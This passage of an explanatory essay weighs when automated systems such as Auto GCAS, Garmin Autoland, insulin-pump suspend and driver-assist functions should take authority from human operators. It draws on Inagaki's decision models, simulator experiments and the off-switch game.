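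This is probably the easiest kind of system authority to defend under overload. The pilots had already decided to climb and had shown it with the throttles. A system that retracted the speed brake without a command would have been carrying out their decision.

### Pulling a fighter away from the ground

Fighter pilots can be both incapacitated and overloaded. Hard turns can drain blood from the brain and make a pilot pass out, and a conscious pilot can become too absorbed in a target to watch the ground. Lockheed Martin cites US Air Force statistics in which flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths.

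Auto GCAS has to find the last moment when a recovery will still work, and the height at which this happens varies. The computer repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery started now and compares it with a stored terrain map. It starts the recovery only when waiting any longer would use up the safe margin between that path and the ground.

For example, a fighter diving at 45 degrees at 200 metres per second (about 390 knots) loses roughly 300 metres before it is level if it pulls five g, which puts it on a curve with a radius of about a kilometre. If it is upside down and needs two seconds to roll upright first, it loses nearly 300 metres more. The computer therefore has to act at about twice the height if the aircraft is inverted, and higher still if the ground ahead is rising.

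Waiting this long keeps the system from interfering with deliberate low flying and provides evidence about the pilot. A pilot diving with ten seconds to spare may be attacking a target and about to pull out, but a pilot who intended to pull out would have done so before time ran out. The computer doesn't need to measure consciousness or workload, because any pilot still heading for the ground at that point needs help. Lockheed Martin says the system protects pilots whether they are distracted, overloaded or unconscious.

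One of the pilots it saved, a student training with the Arizona Air National Guard, blacked out during a high-speed manoeuvre and came round during the recovery.

Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, one of which carried two people, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. This figure may be out of date, because it matches the one on a Lockheed Martin page whose fleet information dates from about 2019. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives a count of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. It also says the system can prevent 98 per cent of these crashes, but this is an estimate by one of the system's developers.

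Auto GCAS acts only when there is almost no height left, so its saves are more convincing evidence that the pilots would have died than those of a system that steps in early. Some pilots do wake up in time. NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) reports that in December 2025 a Taiwanese pilot passed out in an F-16 that did not have the system. The aircraft fell from 20,000 feet to 6,000 feet before repeated radio calls from another pilot woke him and he recovered. Auto GCAS would have left him most of that time to wake up. Taiwan's air force had also lost F-16 pilots in 2020 and 2022 in crashes that NOWnews attributes to the same kind of blackout.

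One weakness of Auto GCAS is that it depends on other equipment. After another Taiwanese F-16 crashed into the sea in January 2026, a former F-16 instructor warned in NOWnews against blaming the absence of Auto GCAS, because the system takes its data from the aircraft's mission computer and can't work if that computer has failed. The system also waits until the last moment to act, which leaves little room for errors in the terrain map or the predicted path.

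### Landing an aircraft for its pilots

Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, developed Emergency Autoland in response to the Learjet crash. It is a much larger intervention than a fighter's pull-up. A pilot or passenger can start it with a button. It can also start on its own if the pilot has not touched the controls for some time or if the cabin loses pressure. After a pressure loss, a separate function called Emergency Descent Mode first takes the aircraft down towards thicker air, and Autoland follows if that mode stays on.

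According to The Air Current, the system then takes over the autopilot and throttle and either holds the aircraft level or climbs to avoid nearby terrain. Meanwhile, it chooses an airport based on runway dimensions, wind, rain and other conditions. It flies there and broadcasts its position and intentions by radio. Near the airport, it lowers the flaps and landing gear. It then lands, steers along the centre of the runway, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engines.

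Autoland's first emergency use in service came on 20 December 2025. Two pilots were flying a Beechcraft King Air B200 from Aspen, Colorado, without passengers. As they climbed through 23,000 feet, the cabin rapidly lost pressure, and both pilots put on oxygen masks. Buffalo River Aviation, which operated the aircraft, said that Emergency Descent Mode and Autoland then "automatically engaged exactly as designed". The system flew the aircraft to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver and landed it safely. On the way, it announced by radio that the pilot was incapacitated, although neither pilot was.

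AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) includes a statement from the company explaining why the crew decided to leave the system on. The aircraft was in cloud and icing conditions over mountains, and the crew did not know why it had lost pressure. They also could not keep part of the system's help and cancel the rest, which the company called its "binary (all-or-nothing) function". They watched what the system did and were ready to take over if it malfunctioned.

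This account comes from the operating company, not an accident investigator. FlightGlobal reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) opened an investigation but at first said little more than that the pilot had lost contact with air traffic control. The pilots had not spoken publicly when The Air Current examined the case. The claim that the system engaged by itself fits Garmin's design. The crew's reasons are harder to check, and the company had an interest in presenting their decision as a good one.

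If the account is right, the system started a mode change that no one had requested, on the mistaken assumption that the pilots could not act, and the pilots accepted the change anyway. A strict defender of the user-in-charge principle would object to how the change began, but a looser reading of the principle leaves little to object to, because two conscious pilots could have cancelled the system and chose not to.

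Phil Straub, who runs Garmin's aviation division, told The Air Current that a flight that has lost its pilots has little chance of ending well. This allowed Garmin to certify Autoland to a lower standard of reliability than the automatic landing systems on airliners. Designers of large airliners aim for no more than one catastrophic event in a billion flight hours, and Straub said that requiring the same of Autoland would have put it out of reach for many small aircraft. The King Air's flight manual supplement limits the use of Autoland to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation.

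That reasoning is sound for an aircraft with nobody able to fly it, but it doesn't apply to one with two conscious pilots. The pilots may be more reliable than the system, and they may lack information they need to supervise it. For example, Autoland can't perform a go-around (abandoning a landing and climbing away for another attempt), and The Air Current found that the flight manual supplement doesn't mention this. A crew that left the system on, expecting it to go around if the runway was blocked, would be making a serious mistake.

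By October 2026 Garmin had equipped more than 2,500 aircraft with Autoland, up from about 1,700 at the time of the Colorado landing. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) still reported only one recorded real-world activation. That success shows that the system can work in service, but it is very little evidence of how often it will. A system that failed half the time would have a 50% chance of succeeding on its first attempt. Garmin's testing, which began in 2014 and produced the first fully automatic landing in early 2016, is better evidence of Autoland's reliability.

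### Unresponsive drivers and sleeping pump wearers

Several carmakers sell systems that stop the car when the driver no longer responds. If Volkswagen's Emergency Assist detects signs that the driver has stopped steering and using the pedals, it sounds warnings and jolts the brakes to rouse them. If this fails, the car switches on its hazard lights, stays in its lane and slows to a stop. Drivers who start responding again can take over by steering or using the pedals. Some Japanese coaches also have a button that lets passengers start an emergency stop if the driver collapses.

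The car can give several warnings because it can keep itself in its lane in the meantime. But stopping is riskier than pulling a fighter away from the ground, because another vehicle may hit a car stopped on a motorway. Some newer systems try to reach the edge of the road first, which reduces that danger but requires them to judge gaps in traffic. There seems to be no public count of lives saved like the one for Auto GCAS, so the case for these systems rests mainly on how bad the alternative is, a moving car with no one driving it.

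Insulin pumps provide much better evidence. People with type 1 diabetes need insulin to lower their blood glucose, but too much can cause seizures, unconsciousness or death. The danger is greatest at night, when the wearer may sleep through an alarm. Some pumps therefore have a threshold-suspend feature. When a sensor under the skin estimates that the wearer's glucose has fallen to a preset level, the pump sounds an alarm and stops delivering insulin. The wearer can restart it at once, but if they don't respond, it stays off for two hours and then resumes.

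Bergenstal, Klonoff, Garg and colleagues (2013), in *Threshold-Based Insulin-Pump Interruption for Reduction of Hypoglycemia*, tested this feature in the ASPIRE In-Home trial. They randomly assigned 247 people with type 1 diabetes who had recently had low glucose at night to a pump with threshold suspend (121 people) or a pump without it (126), and followed them at home for three months. Both groups wore glucose sensors, so the comparison measured the effect of letting the pump act, beyond that of monitoring alone.

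The main measure combined how low each person's glucose fell at night with how long it stayed low. It was 37.5 per cent lower in the group with threshold suspend. That group had 1.5 night-time episodes of low glucose a week, compared with 2.2 in the comparison group. Four people in the comparison group had a severe episode and nobody in the threshold-suspend group did, although four cases are too few to prove much.

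A pump that stops insulin can also do harm, because too little insulin raises glucose and can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous condition. Nobody in the trial developed it, and long-term glucose control changed by about the same amount in both groups. Pumps stayed off for the full two hours at night on 1,438 occasions, after which the average sensor reading was 92.6 milligrams per decilitre, within the normal range.

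Medtronic, the pump's manufacturer, funded the trial, and the participants knew which kind of pump they had. Even so, the trial is stronger evidence than a count of saves, because it includes a comparison group and records the harm as well as the benefit. People who had the feature still had low glucose at night more than once a week, partly because stopping the pump does not remove insulin already in the body.

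### Does this success carry over to busy operators?

A defender of the user-in-charge principle can accept all this evidence and reply that these systems work because each has a narrow task and acts briefly. Auto GCAS flies one manoeuvre for a few seconds, and a threshold-suspend pump only stops and starts. Neither has to assess a complicated situation, so their success is weak evidence about a system that rearranges the work of a busy crew.

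This applies to the fighter and the pump but doesn't quite describe Autoland, whose task was neither brief nor especially narrow. One of its radio messages in Colorado announced a landing in 19 minutes, and during a flight it has to choose an airport, plan a route, deal with the weather and land. Anna Dietrich, an aviation policy consultant, told The Air Current that automating every task in a function is generally safer because it reduces or removes the errors that arise when people and machines work together. Autoland may have succeeded partly because it took over the whole job and needed nothing from the crew.

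Whether the system should act alone probably depends less on the size of the task than on whether there is any doubt about what the operator would want. An unconscious pilot would want the aircraft to avoid the ground and then land, and a sleeping pump wearer would want to survive the night, so the system can act on these goals without asking. A needless pump stop also usually does little harm, because the wearer can reverse it and the pump restarts by itself.

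It is harder for a system to judge what to take over, and when, if the operator is overloaded rather than incapacitated. When a control-room operator is dealing with several alarms at once, a system could take over a pump, a valve or the alarms. The best choice depends on what the operator believes has gone wrong, what they have already tried and what they plan to do next. Taking over the wrong task may undo part of that plan. The system also can't wait until the last moment, as Auto GCAS does, because overload usually has no clear last moment, and waiting for performance to collapse would be too late to relieve the operator.

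However, the record of Auto GCAS gives some direct support to system authority under overload. It acts for conscious pilots who are too busy to notice the ground, and nobody seriously argues that it should act only for unconscious ones. The strength of this support is unclear because Lockheed Martin's total does not separate pilots who were unconscious from those who had lost track of the ground. The same reasoning applies to retracting the speed brake automatically at Cali. In both cases, a system can infer with great confidence what the pilot wants, and a delay of a few seconds could be fatal. Where either condition is missing, these systems provide much weaker evidence for system authority.

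The King Air flight shows that a system for overloaded operators would also need to let them hand over some tasks and keep others. The crew had a lot to do and might have preferred to let the system fly while they handled the radio, but Autoland had taken over the radio too. A pilot in the area recorded one of the crew saying that they could talk only on the emergency frequency, and someone else replying that they would have to cancel Autoland to change it. Straub told The Air Current that Garmin had thought more about keeping frightened passengers away from the controls than about what a conscious pilot might want to do.

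## The case for letting authority depend on the situation

Auto GCAS leaves the pilot in charge until almost the last moment and then lets the system take over. Inagaki, a risk engineer at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, argues that authority in other systems should also shift with circumstances. He calls the principle of human-centred automation reasonable, but he denies that operators should have the final say "at all times and for every occasion". He does not want the system to have it permanently either, because computers also fail. He later worked with Sheridan, of the ten-level scale, on applying this view to cars.

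Operators sometimes know things that the sensors miss, which favors giving them authority, but they sometimes respond too late, which favors the system. Which matters more in a particular case depends on how often each happens and how serious the consequences are, and a general principle cannot establish either. Inagaki therefore thinks that qualitative argument alone cannot settle who should have authority, and he calls for mathematical models, computer simulations and experiments.

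The answer may also depend on who the operator is. Billings wrote that the user "almost always has more knowledge of the world state" than the machine. Inagaki (2008), in *Smart Collaboration Between Humans and Machines Based on Mutual Understanding*, objects that this varies a good deal between fields. Most drivers, unlike airline pilots, get no further instruction once they have a licence. People's abilities decline with age and vary from hour to hour, and machines improve, so a division of authority that suited drivers and cars in one decade may not suit them in the next.

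### Stopping or continuing a take-off

Inagaki's most detailed example is an engine failure during the take-off roll. The pilot has a second or two to decide whether to stop or continue, depending on whether the aircraft has reached the decision speed, V1. V1 marks the latest point at which the pilot can take the first action to stop, so a pilot who is still deciding when the aircraft reaches it has to take off. V1 varies with the aircraft's weight, the runway and the conditions.

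The engine alert may be false. Other events, such as a burst tyre or a bird strike, can produce symptoms like those of an engine failure. Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety*, sets out a model that includes this uncertainty. The pilot may judge the alert correct, judge it false, or hesitate. Any of the three can happen whether the alert is correct or not, so the model has six combinations, each with its own probability.

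Inagaki considers two policies for a pilot who hesitates but still has to act. The pilot assumes that the engine has failed under the trustful policy and that it is working under the distrustful one.

Wrong or late decisions lead to three kinds of loss. If the pilot continues the take-off when stopping was right, the aircraft has to dump fuel until it is light enough to land and then make an emergency landing. If the pilot stops when continuing was right, the take-off is aborted unnecessarily. If the pilot begins to stop after V1, the aircraft may run off the end of the runway.

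Inagaki calculates the expected loss, given that an alert has sounded, by multiplying the loss from each outcome by its probability and adding up the results. He does this for an automated system, a pilot with the trustful policy and a pilot with the distrustful one. How the three compare depends on when the alert comes.

| When the alert comes | Who can begin to stop by V1 | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
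| Far below V1 | Pilot and system | Pilot |
| Below V1 but near it | The system, and a pilot who does not hesitate | Depends on the case |
| Almost at V1 | Only the system | Depends on the case |
| So close to V1 that it is too late to stop | Neither | System |

Far below V1, the pilot's expected loss is no greater than the system's under either policy, even though the pilot may be slow or mistaken. This is probably because the pilot has time to recognise some false alerts, whereas the system would stop the aircraft for all of them.

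In the last row, it is too late to stop safely, so continuing is right whether or not the engine has failed. The system can make this decision using only the aircraft's speed, which it can measure well, without determining whether the alert is true. A pilot may hesitate, decide that the engine has failed and start braking when there is no longer enough runway.

In the third row, the system can stop in time and the pilot can't, but the system is still not always the better choice. If the alert is false, the system will abort a take-off at high speed in an aircraft with nothing wrong with it, whereas a pilot who continued would have taken off normally. Being faster than the operator is therefore not enough to justify giving the system authority.

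The distrustful policy does at least as well as the trustful one in all four rows. Under this model, a pilot who can't tell whether an engine alert is correct should assume that the engine works. This makes sense near V1, because a pilot who hesitates before believing the alert will start braking late.

In the original 2000 paper, Inagaki concluded that the decision should be neither fully automated nor always left to the pilot. This result is mathematical and depends on its assumptions, one of which is that the aircraft can fly once it has passed V1. If a collision with birds had damaged more than one engine, a pilot might have good reason to stop after V1, but a system that used only speed to decide would continue the takeoff.

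### Improving the display instead

People who want the pilot to keep authority can argue that the fault lies in the display. In a modern cockpit, the pilot sees the words "Engine failure", which mean "stop" before V1 and "go" after it. The pilot has to work out which applies, and Inagaki thinks this causes some of the errors. He suggests displaying "Go" or "Abort" instead. In his model, this change makes the expected losses of the pilot and the system equal in the last row of the table, which removes the reason for taking authority away from the pilot in that case.

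In *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation*, Inagaki, Takae and Moray (1999) found in an experiment that a "Go" or "Abort" message worked better than an engine-failure caution. But they also noted what they called the "time-fragility" of such messages. An aircraft accelerates during its take-off roll, so "Abort" can be right when it appears and wrong a moment later. They argued that this might affect how far pilots trust the automation and themselves, and proposed a display that would show the time limit.

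In another experiment from 1999, the same researchers tested whether a better display was enough. Using a simulator of a two-engine aircraft, they varied the display, the timing of the alert and the division of authority. Either the pilot had full authority, or the computer could take over and continue the take-off if it calculated that the pilot could no longer begin to stop before V1. The clearer display helped pilots make the right decision, but Inagaki reports that some overruns still happened when pilots had full authority, while none happened when the computer could take over.

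The second finding follows almost directly from the design, because a computer that continues the take-off whenever it is too late to stop prevents the one action that causes this kind of overrun. The first finding is more informative, because it shows that some pilots still braked too late despite displayed instructions. The experiment didn't measure how much harm the computer would do in real flying by continuing when it shouldn't.

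### A worked example

A simplified calculation with invented figures shows how the answer can change. Suppose a system gives an alert, and either the system or the operator decides whether to act on it. Let *p* be the chance that the alert is true. If it is true, the operator misses it or acts too late with probability *m*, causing a loss of *M*. If it is false, the operator acts on it anyway with probability *f*, causing a loss of *F*. The system acts on every alert in time.

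If the system has authority, the only losses come from false alerts, and the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*F*. If the operator has authority, losses come both from missed alerts and from false ones that the operator believes, so the expected loss is *pmM* + (1 − *p*)*fF*. System authority is better when the second amount is larger than the first, which is when

*pmM* > (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)*F*.

The left side is the harm the system prevents by acting when the operator would have failed to, and the right side is the harm it causes by acting on false alerts the operator would have ignored.

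Suppose the operator believes one false alert in ten (*f* = 0.1). The table shows how often the operator would have to miss true alerts before the system should have authority.

| Chance that the alert is true | A miss costs the same as a false action | A miss costs ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | More than 10% of the time | More than 1% |
| 50% | More than 90% | More than 9% |
| 10% | Never | More than 81% |

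If a miss and a false action are equally harmful and the alert is right nine times in ten, the system should take over from an operator who misses more than one true alert in ten. If the alert is right only half the time, the operator should keep authority unless they miss more than nine in ten. The threshold changes only because the alert is less reliable, since the operator is equally competent in both cases.

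A good sensor can still give alerts that are often wrong. If an engine fails on one take-off in 100,000, and the sensor detects every failure but also gives a false alert on one take-off in 100,000, about half of its alerts will be false. A reliability figure of 99.999 per cent is therefore not enough to determine how far to trust the sensor's alerts.

Giving the system authority may not be justified even when the operator is certain not to respond. If *m* is 1 and the two costs are equal, the system should act only if the alert is more than about 47 per cent likely to be true. This explains the third row of Inagaki's table. It also fits the case for Auto GCAS, which waits until a false alert is very unlikely and then prevents a loss far worse than an unnecessary pull-up.

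### Missed actions and wrong actions

The calculation treats every failure by the operator as a failure to act, but operators can also do something they shouldn't. In *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) analyse both kinds of failure in driving. In one case, the car ahead brakes sharply and the distracted driver does not brake. In the other, the driver is about to change lanes without noticing a faster car approaching from behind. In *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour*, Inagaki (2011) calls the first kind omission-like and the second commission-like.

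In either case, the system can warn the driver or act. Acting means applying the brakes in the first case and preventing the driver from steering into the other lane in the second.

To help with a missed action, the system has to recognise that the car ahead is braking sharply and then notice that the driver isn't braking. It does the first with probability *h* and the second with probability *n*. Inagaki and Sheridan assume that the two judgements fail independently, so automatic braking prevents the accident with probability *hn*. A warning works only if the driver also responds in time, which happens with probability *r*, so it prevents the accident with probability *hnr*.

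With invented values of 0.95 for *h*, 0.99 for *n* and 0.8 for *r*, automatic braking would prevent about 94 per cent of these accidents and a warning about 75 per cent. Other values would change the size of the gap, but a warning can never prevent more accidents than braking, because it depends on everything braking depends on and also on the driver's response.

Warnings and automatic braking are equally likely to occur when there is no danger, because both depend on the same judgements by the computer. An unnecessary warning annoys drivers and may teach them to distrust the system, but unnecessary braking could cause the car behind to run into them. The computer can reduce both errors by waiting for more information. Waiting makes a warning less useful, because the driver has less time to respond, but it affects automatic braking much less.

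Wrong actions are harder for the system to handle. A car's computer can easily tell whether the driver is pressing the brake pedal. But to prevent a lane change, it has to infer what the driver intends, for example from more frequent glances at the side mirror, and then check whether the other lane is clear. It can make a mistake at either step. Drivers also disagree about how large a gap is safe, so no single setting will suit all of them.

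Inagaki and Sheridan consider two ways to stop the lane change. In hard protection, the car ignores the driver's steering for a while and the driver can't override it. In soft protection, the steering wheel becomes stiffer, but a driver who pushes harder can still change lanes. Hard protection is more likely to prevent a collision because it doesn't depend on the driver giving up the lane change. But if the computer is wrong and the lane is clear, hard protection blocks a safe lane change, whereas with soft protection the driver only has to push harder.

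Inagaki and Sheridan describe this drawback of hard protection as a lost chance to change lanes, but it could be much worse. If the driver is steering around a pedestrian, the system would cause a collision by holding the car in its lane.

Acting can disturb the driver less than warning does when the computer wrongly infers that the driver wants to change lanes. If the computer stiffens the wheel, the driver may not notice, because they aren't trying to turn it, whereas an unnecessary warning is always noticeable. But this advantage exists only if the system gives no indication of what it is doing, which makes it the kind of strong and silent automation that Woods described.

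Inagaki and Sheridan conclude that system-initiated changes are "effective and indispensable" for avoiding accidents of these two kinds. Their equations support "effective" better than "indispensable". They show that system action prevents more of the accidents the system was built to prevent. To show that system action is better overall, Inagaki and Sheridan would also have to count the accidents caused by unnecessary braking and blocked steering, which they do not estimate. In the terms of the worked example, they compare the misses but leave out *F*.

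### What drivers did in the simulator

Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai (2007), in *Support by Warning or by Action*, tested drivers in a moving-base simulator with no support, with spoken or other audible warnings, and with a system that took control to avoid an accident. Both kinds of support prevented accidents. How well drivers accepted them depended on the situation, and drivers accepted a change that the system started as long as the change could not surprise them.

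*Adaptive Automation via Driver Behavior Monitoring* (Inagaki and Itoh, 2006) reports crash counts from an experiment with the same three conditions. Ten students drove at about 80 kilometres an hour on a simulated motorway while doing mental arithmetic meant to distract them from the traffic. In one scenario, roadworks closed the driver's lane while a faster car was approaching in the blind spot. If the driver began to move over, the system either warned the driver or cancelled the steering. In another scenario, a car cut in front and braked, and the system either warned the driver or applied the brakes. Each driver faced each scenario twice under each condition.

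| Danger | Crashes with no support | With a warning | With automatic control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver moves into the path of a faster car | 13 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Another car cuts in and brakes | 7 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The braking results agree with Inagaki and Sheridan's analysis, but the steering results do not. Hard protection should have prevented the most crashes, but there were three with it and one with the warning. These numbers are too small to show which was better. The comparison with no support is less reliable than it looks, because everyone drove without support first and may have improved with practice.

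The drivers' opinions are more informative. In the lane-change scenario, they rated the warning and the steering control as about equally effective, but found the warning more acceptable. In the braking scenario, their ratings of the warning and the automatic braking did not differ significantly in effectiveness or acceptability. Inagaki and Itoh recommend a warning for the first situation and automatic braking for the second.

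Inagaki and Sheridan suggest this may be because people accept a system that does what they have failed to do, but resist one that stops them from doing what they want. This is close to the distinction between an unconscious pilot and a busy one. A system that brakes when the driver hasn't is usually not opposing any decision, while one that holds the wheel against the driver is. Inagaki sees no serious concern about the first kind of authority but calls the second controversial.

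This evidence has an important limit, because the computer in the experiments never made a mistake. Drivers accepted automatic braking from a system that never braked without a reason, but they might accept it less readily after it stopped them on an empty road.

Soft protection is a compromise that lets the system start the change and the driver reverse it, but an override is useful only if the operator understands why the system acted. Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai (2008), in *Driver Support Functions under Resource-Limited Situations*, compared soft protection with warnings. Both helped, but warnings sometimes failed to keep the driver safe, and drivers' incorrect reasoning could make soft protection less effective. For example, a driver who feels the wheel stiffen may think the system is reacting to a car that has just gone past, and steer against the resistance into the path of another.

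### Giving a task back

Authority also matters when a system might return a task to the operator. Inagaki imagines a driver using a lane-keeping system that steers the car. The system measures the force on the wheel and detects that the driver has applied almost none for some time. The driver may be drowsy or trust the system too much, and giving back the steering might restore the driver's attention.

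At level 4 on Sheridan's scale, the car tells the driver that he seems bored, which a sleepy driver may ignore. At level 5, it offers to return the steering to him and does so only if he agrees. At level 6, it announces that it will return the steering in a few seconds unless he objects. At level 7, it returns the steering and then tells him. At level 8 or above, it gives no notice, so he may first learn of the change when the car starts to leave its lane.

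Level 6 protects an unconscious fighter pilot, but in the car it gives the steering to a driver who has not answered and may be asleep. Level 5 is safer in the car because the system keeps steering until the driver responds. A designer therefore can't choose one level of automation for a whole vehicle and expect it to be safe for every mode change, because the safe level depends on whether the human or the system will have the task afterwards.

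### When a machine gains by waiting for a person

In artificial-intelligence research, *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) models a robot that is uncertain about what a person wants, rather than about the state of an engine as in the take-off model. The robot does not know how good or bad the person would consider its action. It can act, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide whether to switch it off. If the person chooses reliably, waiting is useful because the person will stop unwanted actions and allow the others.

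Suppose an action gains 10 points if the person wants it and loses 10 if not, and the robot is 60 per cent sure that the person wants it. Acting at once is worth 2 points on average, and switching off is worth nothing. Waiting for the person to decide is worth 6 points if the person never makes a mistake, but only 2, the same as acting, if the person makes the wrong choice 40 per cent of the time. A robot that is 95 per cent sure gains much less by waiting, and gains nothing if the person is wrong more than 5 per cent of the time.

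This is a reason to leave a decision to the operator even if the operator doesn't have better reflexes or sensors. It applies well to a lane change, since the driver may have a purpose the computer doesn't know about, but less well to a take-off, where nobody doubts that the pilot wants to avoid an overrun. In the basic game, the person also has enough time to choose, whereas near V1, waiting for the pilot can cause the accident.

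### Probabilities and costs that nobody has measured

Critics can object that these models need numbers that nobody has. To apply the take-off model, an airline would have to know how often engine alerts are false, how often pilots hesitate when they have a second left, and how much worse an overrun is than an unnecessary stop. In a passage that Inagaki quotes, Sheridan similarly said that using Fitts's list of what people and machines each do better requires data that depend on the context and "are mostly unavailable".

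Accident records don't solve this problem. Inagaki cites a large 1979 study by Treat and colleagues, in which investigators identified recognition errors as a definite cause in 41.4 per cent of accidents and decision errors in 28.6 per cent. The models require the share of all hazards that drivers fail to deal with, and the hazards they deal with successfully seldom leave a record.

Another difficulty is that the costs are partly a matter of judgement. In the worked example, where the alert is right half the time, an operator who misses one true alert in five should keep authority if the two costs are equal, but lose it if a miss is ten times as costly. A designer who already wants the system to have authority can get that result by setting the cost of a miss high enough.

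Some of the conclusions don't need exact numbers, which partly answers the objection. Inagaki's results for alerts far below V1 and for alerts too late to stop hold for all the values his assumptions allow. Only the cases in between need measurement, and rough ranges may be enough for some of those. If an alert is right 90 per cent of the time and a miss is between 10 and 100 times as bad as a false action, the threshold in the worked example lies between 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent. An operator who misses one true alert in 20, or 5 per cent, is above the threshold throughout that range.

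Refusing to use a model does not avoid the problem either. Anyone who says the pilot should always decide is assuming that pilots' errors are rare or minor enough to accept. A model makes that assumption explicit, so others can check it. This seems a good reason to use models to find out what the disagreement is about, but a weaker reason to trust any particular result that depends on guessed values.

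A harder problem is that the probabilities may change when authority does. Inagaki describes an experiment in which 20 students used a simulated cruise control that could brake only gently. When the car ahead braked hard, the students received an alert to brake for themselves. After seven trials with correct alerts, the alert failed to appear, and the students responded significantly more slowly than before. A designer who measured *m*, how often drivers miss hazards, before installing such a system would have the wrong value for drivers who had become used to it.

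According to Inagaki, manufacturers designed automatic emergency brakes to reduce the damage from a collision rather than to prevent it, because Japanese regulators feared that drivers would otherwise stop watching the road. Inagaki considers this fear reasonable but probably mistaken for this kind of system. He argues that drivers rarely see emergency brakes work and gain nothing useful from a system that relieves them for only a few seconds, so he doubts that they would risk their lives for it. His argument is based on drivers' incentives rather than measurements of their behavior.

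Inagaki reports simulations that modelled drivers becoming less vigilant the longer their cruise control worked well. When the car ahead braked sharply, one design only alerted the driver. A second alerted the driver and braked if the driver did not respond. A third, which Inagaki calls level 6.5, alerted the driver and braked at the same moment. The alert alone led to significantly more accidents than either of the other designs. Reliance on automation strengthened the case for system authority here, although the drivers were simulated and lost vigilance according to rules the researchers had written.

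Even with good numbers, something has to determine which situation the operator is in. Near V1, a fraction of a second may determine whether the system can still stop the aircraft, and no pilot could check the computer's judgement in that time. Letting authority depend on the situation therefore gives the system lasting power to classify it, even when the pilot nominally has authority. Pilots might reasonably agree to this before a flight if the boundary is a speed they know and can see on a display. Drivers would find it much harder to agree to a boundary that depends on what a computer infers from their glances in a mirror.

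## What experiments show about operator and system invocation

Rouse argues that overloaded operators have too little attention left to ask for help. If he is right, people who have to switch automation on themselves should use it too little, or do worse on their other tasks because deciding takes effort. They should do better when the system decides for them.

Many of the tests use NASA's Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a set of simulated cockpit tasks, or a close copy of it. Participants use a joystick to hold a drifting marker on a target, switch pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at the right level, and watch lights and gauges for faults. The mode change is usually in the joystick task, called tracking, which the computer takes over for a while and then gives back.

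### People who could choose

People seem to benefit from being able to switch between manual and automatic control. Harris, Hancock and colleagues (1995), in *Performance, Workload, And Fatigue Changes Associated with Automation*, compared tracking that was always manual, always automatic, or switchable by the participant. Participants with seven hours of training did best when they could switch, even though full automation left them with less to do.

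This result supports adaptable automation over a fixed division of work, but it doesn't show that operators decide better than systems, because no system chose when to change modes in any of the three conditions.

*The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, 1993) collects several related experiments for the US Navy. In one of them, Harris, Hancock and Arthur asked whether people use optional automation when they need it. They suspected that pilots might be least likely to switch it on when designers meant it to be used. Eight students worked on the tasks for 100 minutes. During two 20-minute periods, they could turn automatic tracking on and off with a joystick button. In one of these periods, a bar graph also showed them the current workload and the workload over the next two minutes.

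On average, the students used automatic tracking for 280 seconds of the first period and 168 seconds of the second, or 23 per cent and 14 per cent of the time available. The drop was not statistically significant. It fits the idea that tired people ask for less help, but the students may also have needed less help after an hour's practice.

Hancock and Williams, in the same collection, studied how people perform when work suddenly gets harder. Fifteen students did the tasks at one level of difficulty for 100 seconds and then at a higher level for another 100. After the increase, they missed 37 per cent of the signals on the monitoring task, up from 31 per cent, and their tracking error grew by about two-thirds. The overall difficulty of the work mattered more than the size of the increase. This suggests that a system should respond to heavy workload as well as to sudden increases in it. However,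 the students had no automation to call on, so the experiment can't show whether they would have asked for it in time.

### Separating the help from the choice

If people who can switch automation on and off perform better than people who can't, they may have benefited from choosing when to use it, or simply from having more of it. Researchers can separate these explanations with a yoked design, which pairs each person who controls the changes with a partner who doesn't. If the first person's tracking becomes automatic four minutes into the session, the partner's does too, and both return to manual tracking at the same moment. Because both get the same amount of automation, the amount can't explain any difference between them.

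The partner still gets help at moments that suit someone else. When a person requests help by pressing a button, comparing them with the partner measures the benefit of better timing combined with the burden of deciding. When a system reads the person's state and switches automatically, nobody has to decide, so the comparison mainly measures the benefit of timing.

Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, used this design for both kinds of invocation. They ran two experiments, each with 40 undergraduates, and analysed the results of 36 from each. Every participant practised for 20 minutes and then completed three 15-minute trials.

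In one experiment, the system switched tracking between manual and automatic based on the participant's electrical brain activity (EEG), to keep the participant's engagement steady. In the other, participants pressed the space bar to automate tracking for ten seconds. The researchers told them to do this as often as they needed to perform at their best. In both experiments, half the participants were yoked partners.

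| Group | Tracking error | Fuel error | Faults detected | Reported workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG switched the mode | 29.8 | 159.8 | 87% | 58.6 |
| Partners of the EEG group | 28.1 | 146.3 | 77% | 63.3 |
| Participants pressed a button | 33.6 | 182.8 | 89% | 73.5 |
| Partners of the button group | 27.2 | 127.7 | 82% | 60.5 |

The EEG group did not differ significantly from its partners on any of these measures, so the experiment did not show that switching according to a person's own brain activity is better than switching according to a stranger's. But with about 18 people in each group, it could reliably detect only differences of nearly one standard deviation or more. The gap in fault detection, 87 per cent against 77 per cent, is about 0.4 standard deviations. An experiment of this size would miss a real difference of that size about four times in five.

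Participants who chose when to get help by pressing the button controlled their fuel significantly worse than their partners, who got help at times someone else chose. The button users also reported significantly more workload. Bailey and colleagues explain that these participants had the extra task of watching their own performance and deciding when it was slipping. This supports Rouse's argument.

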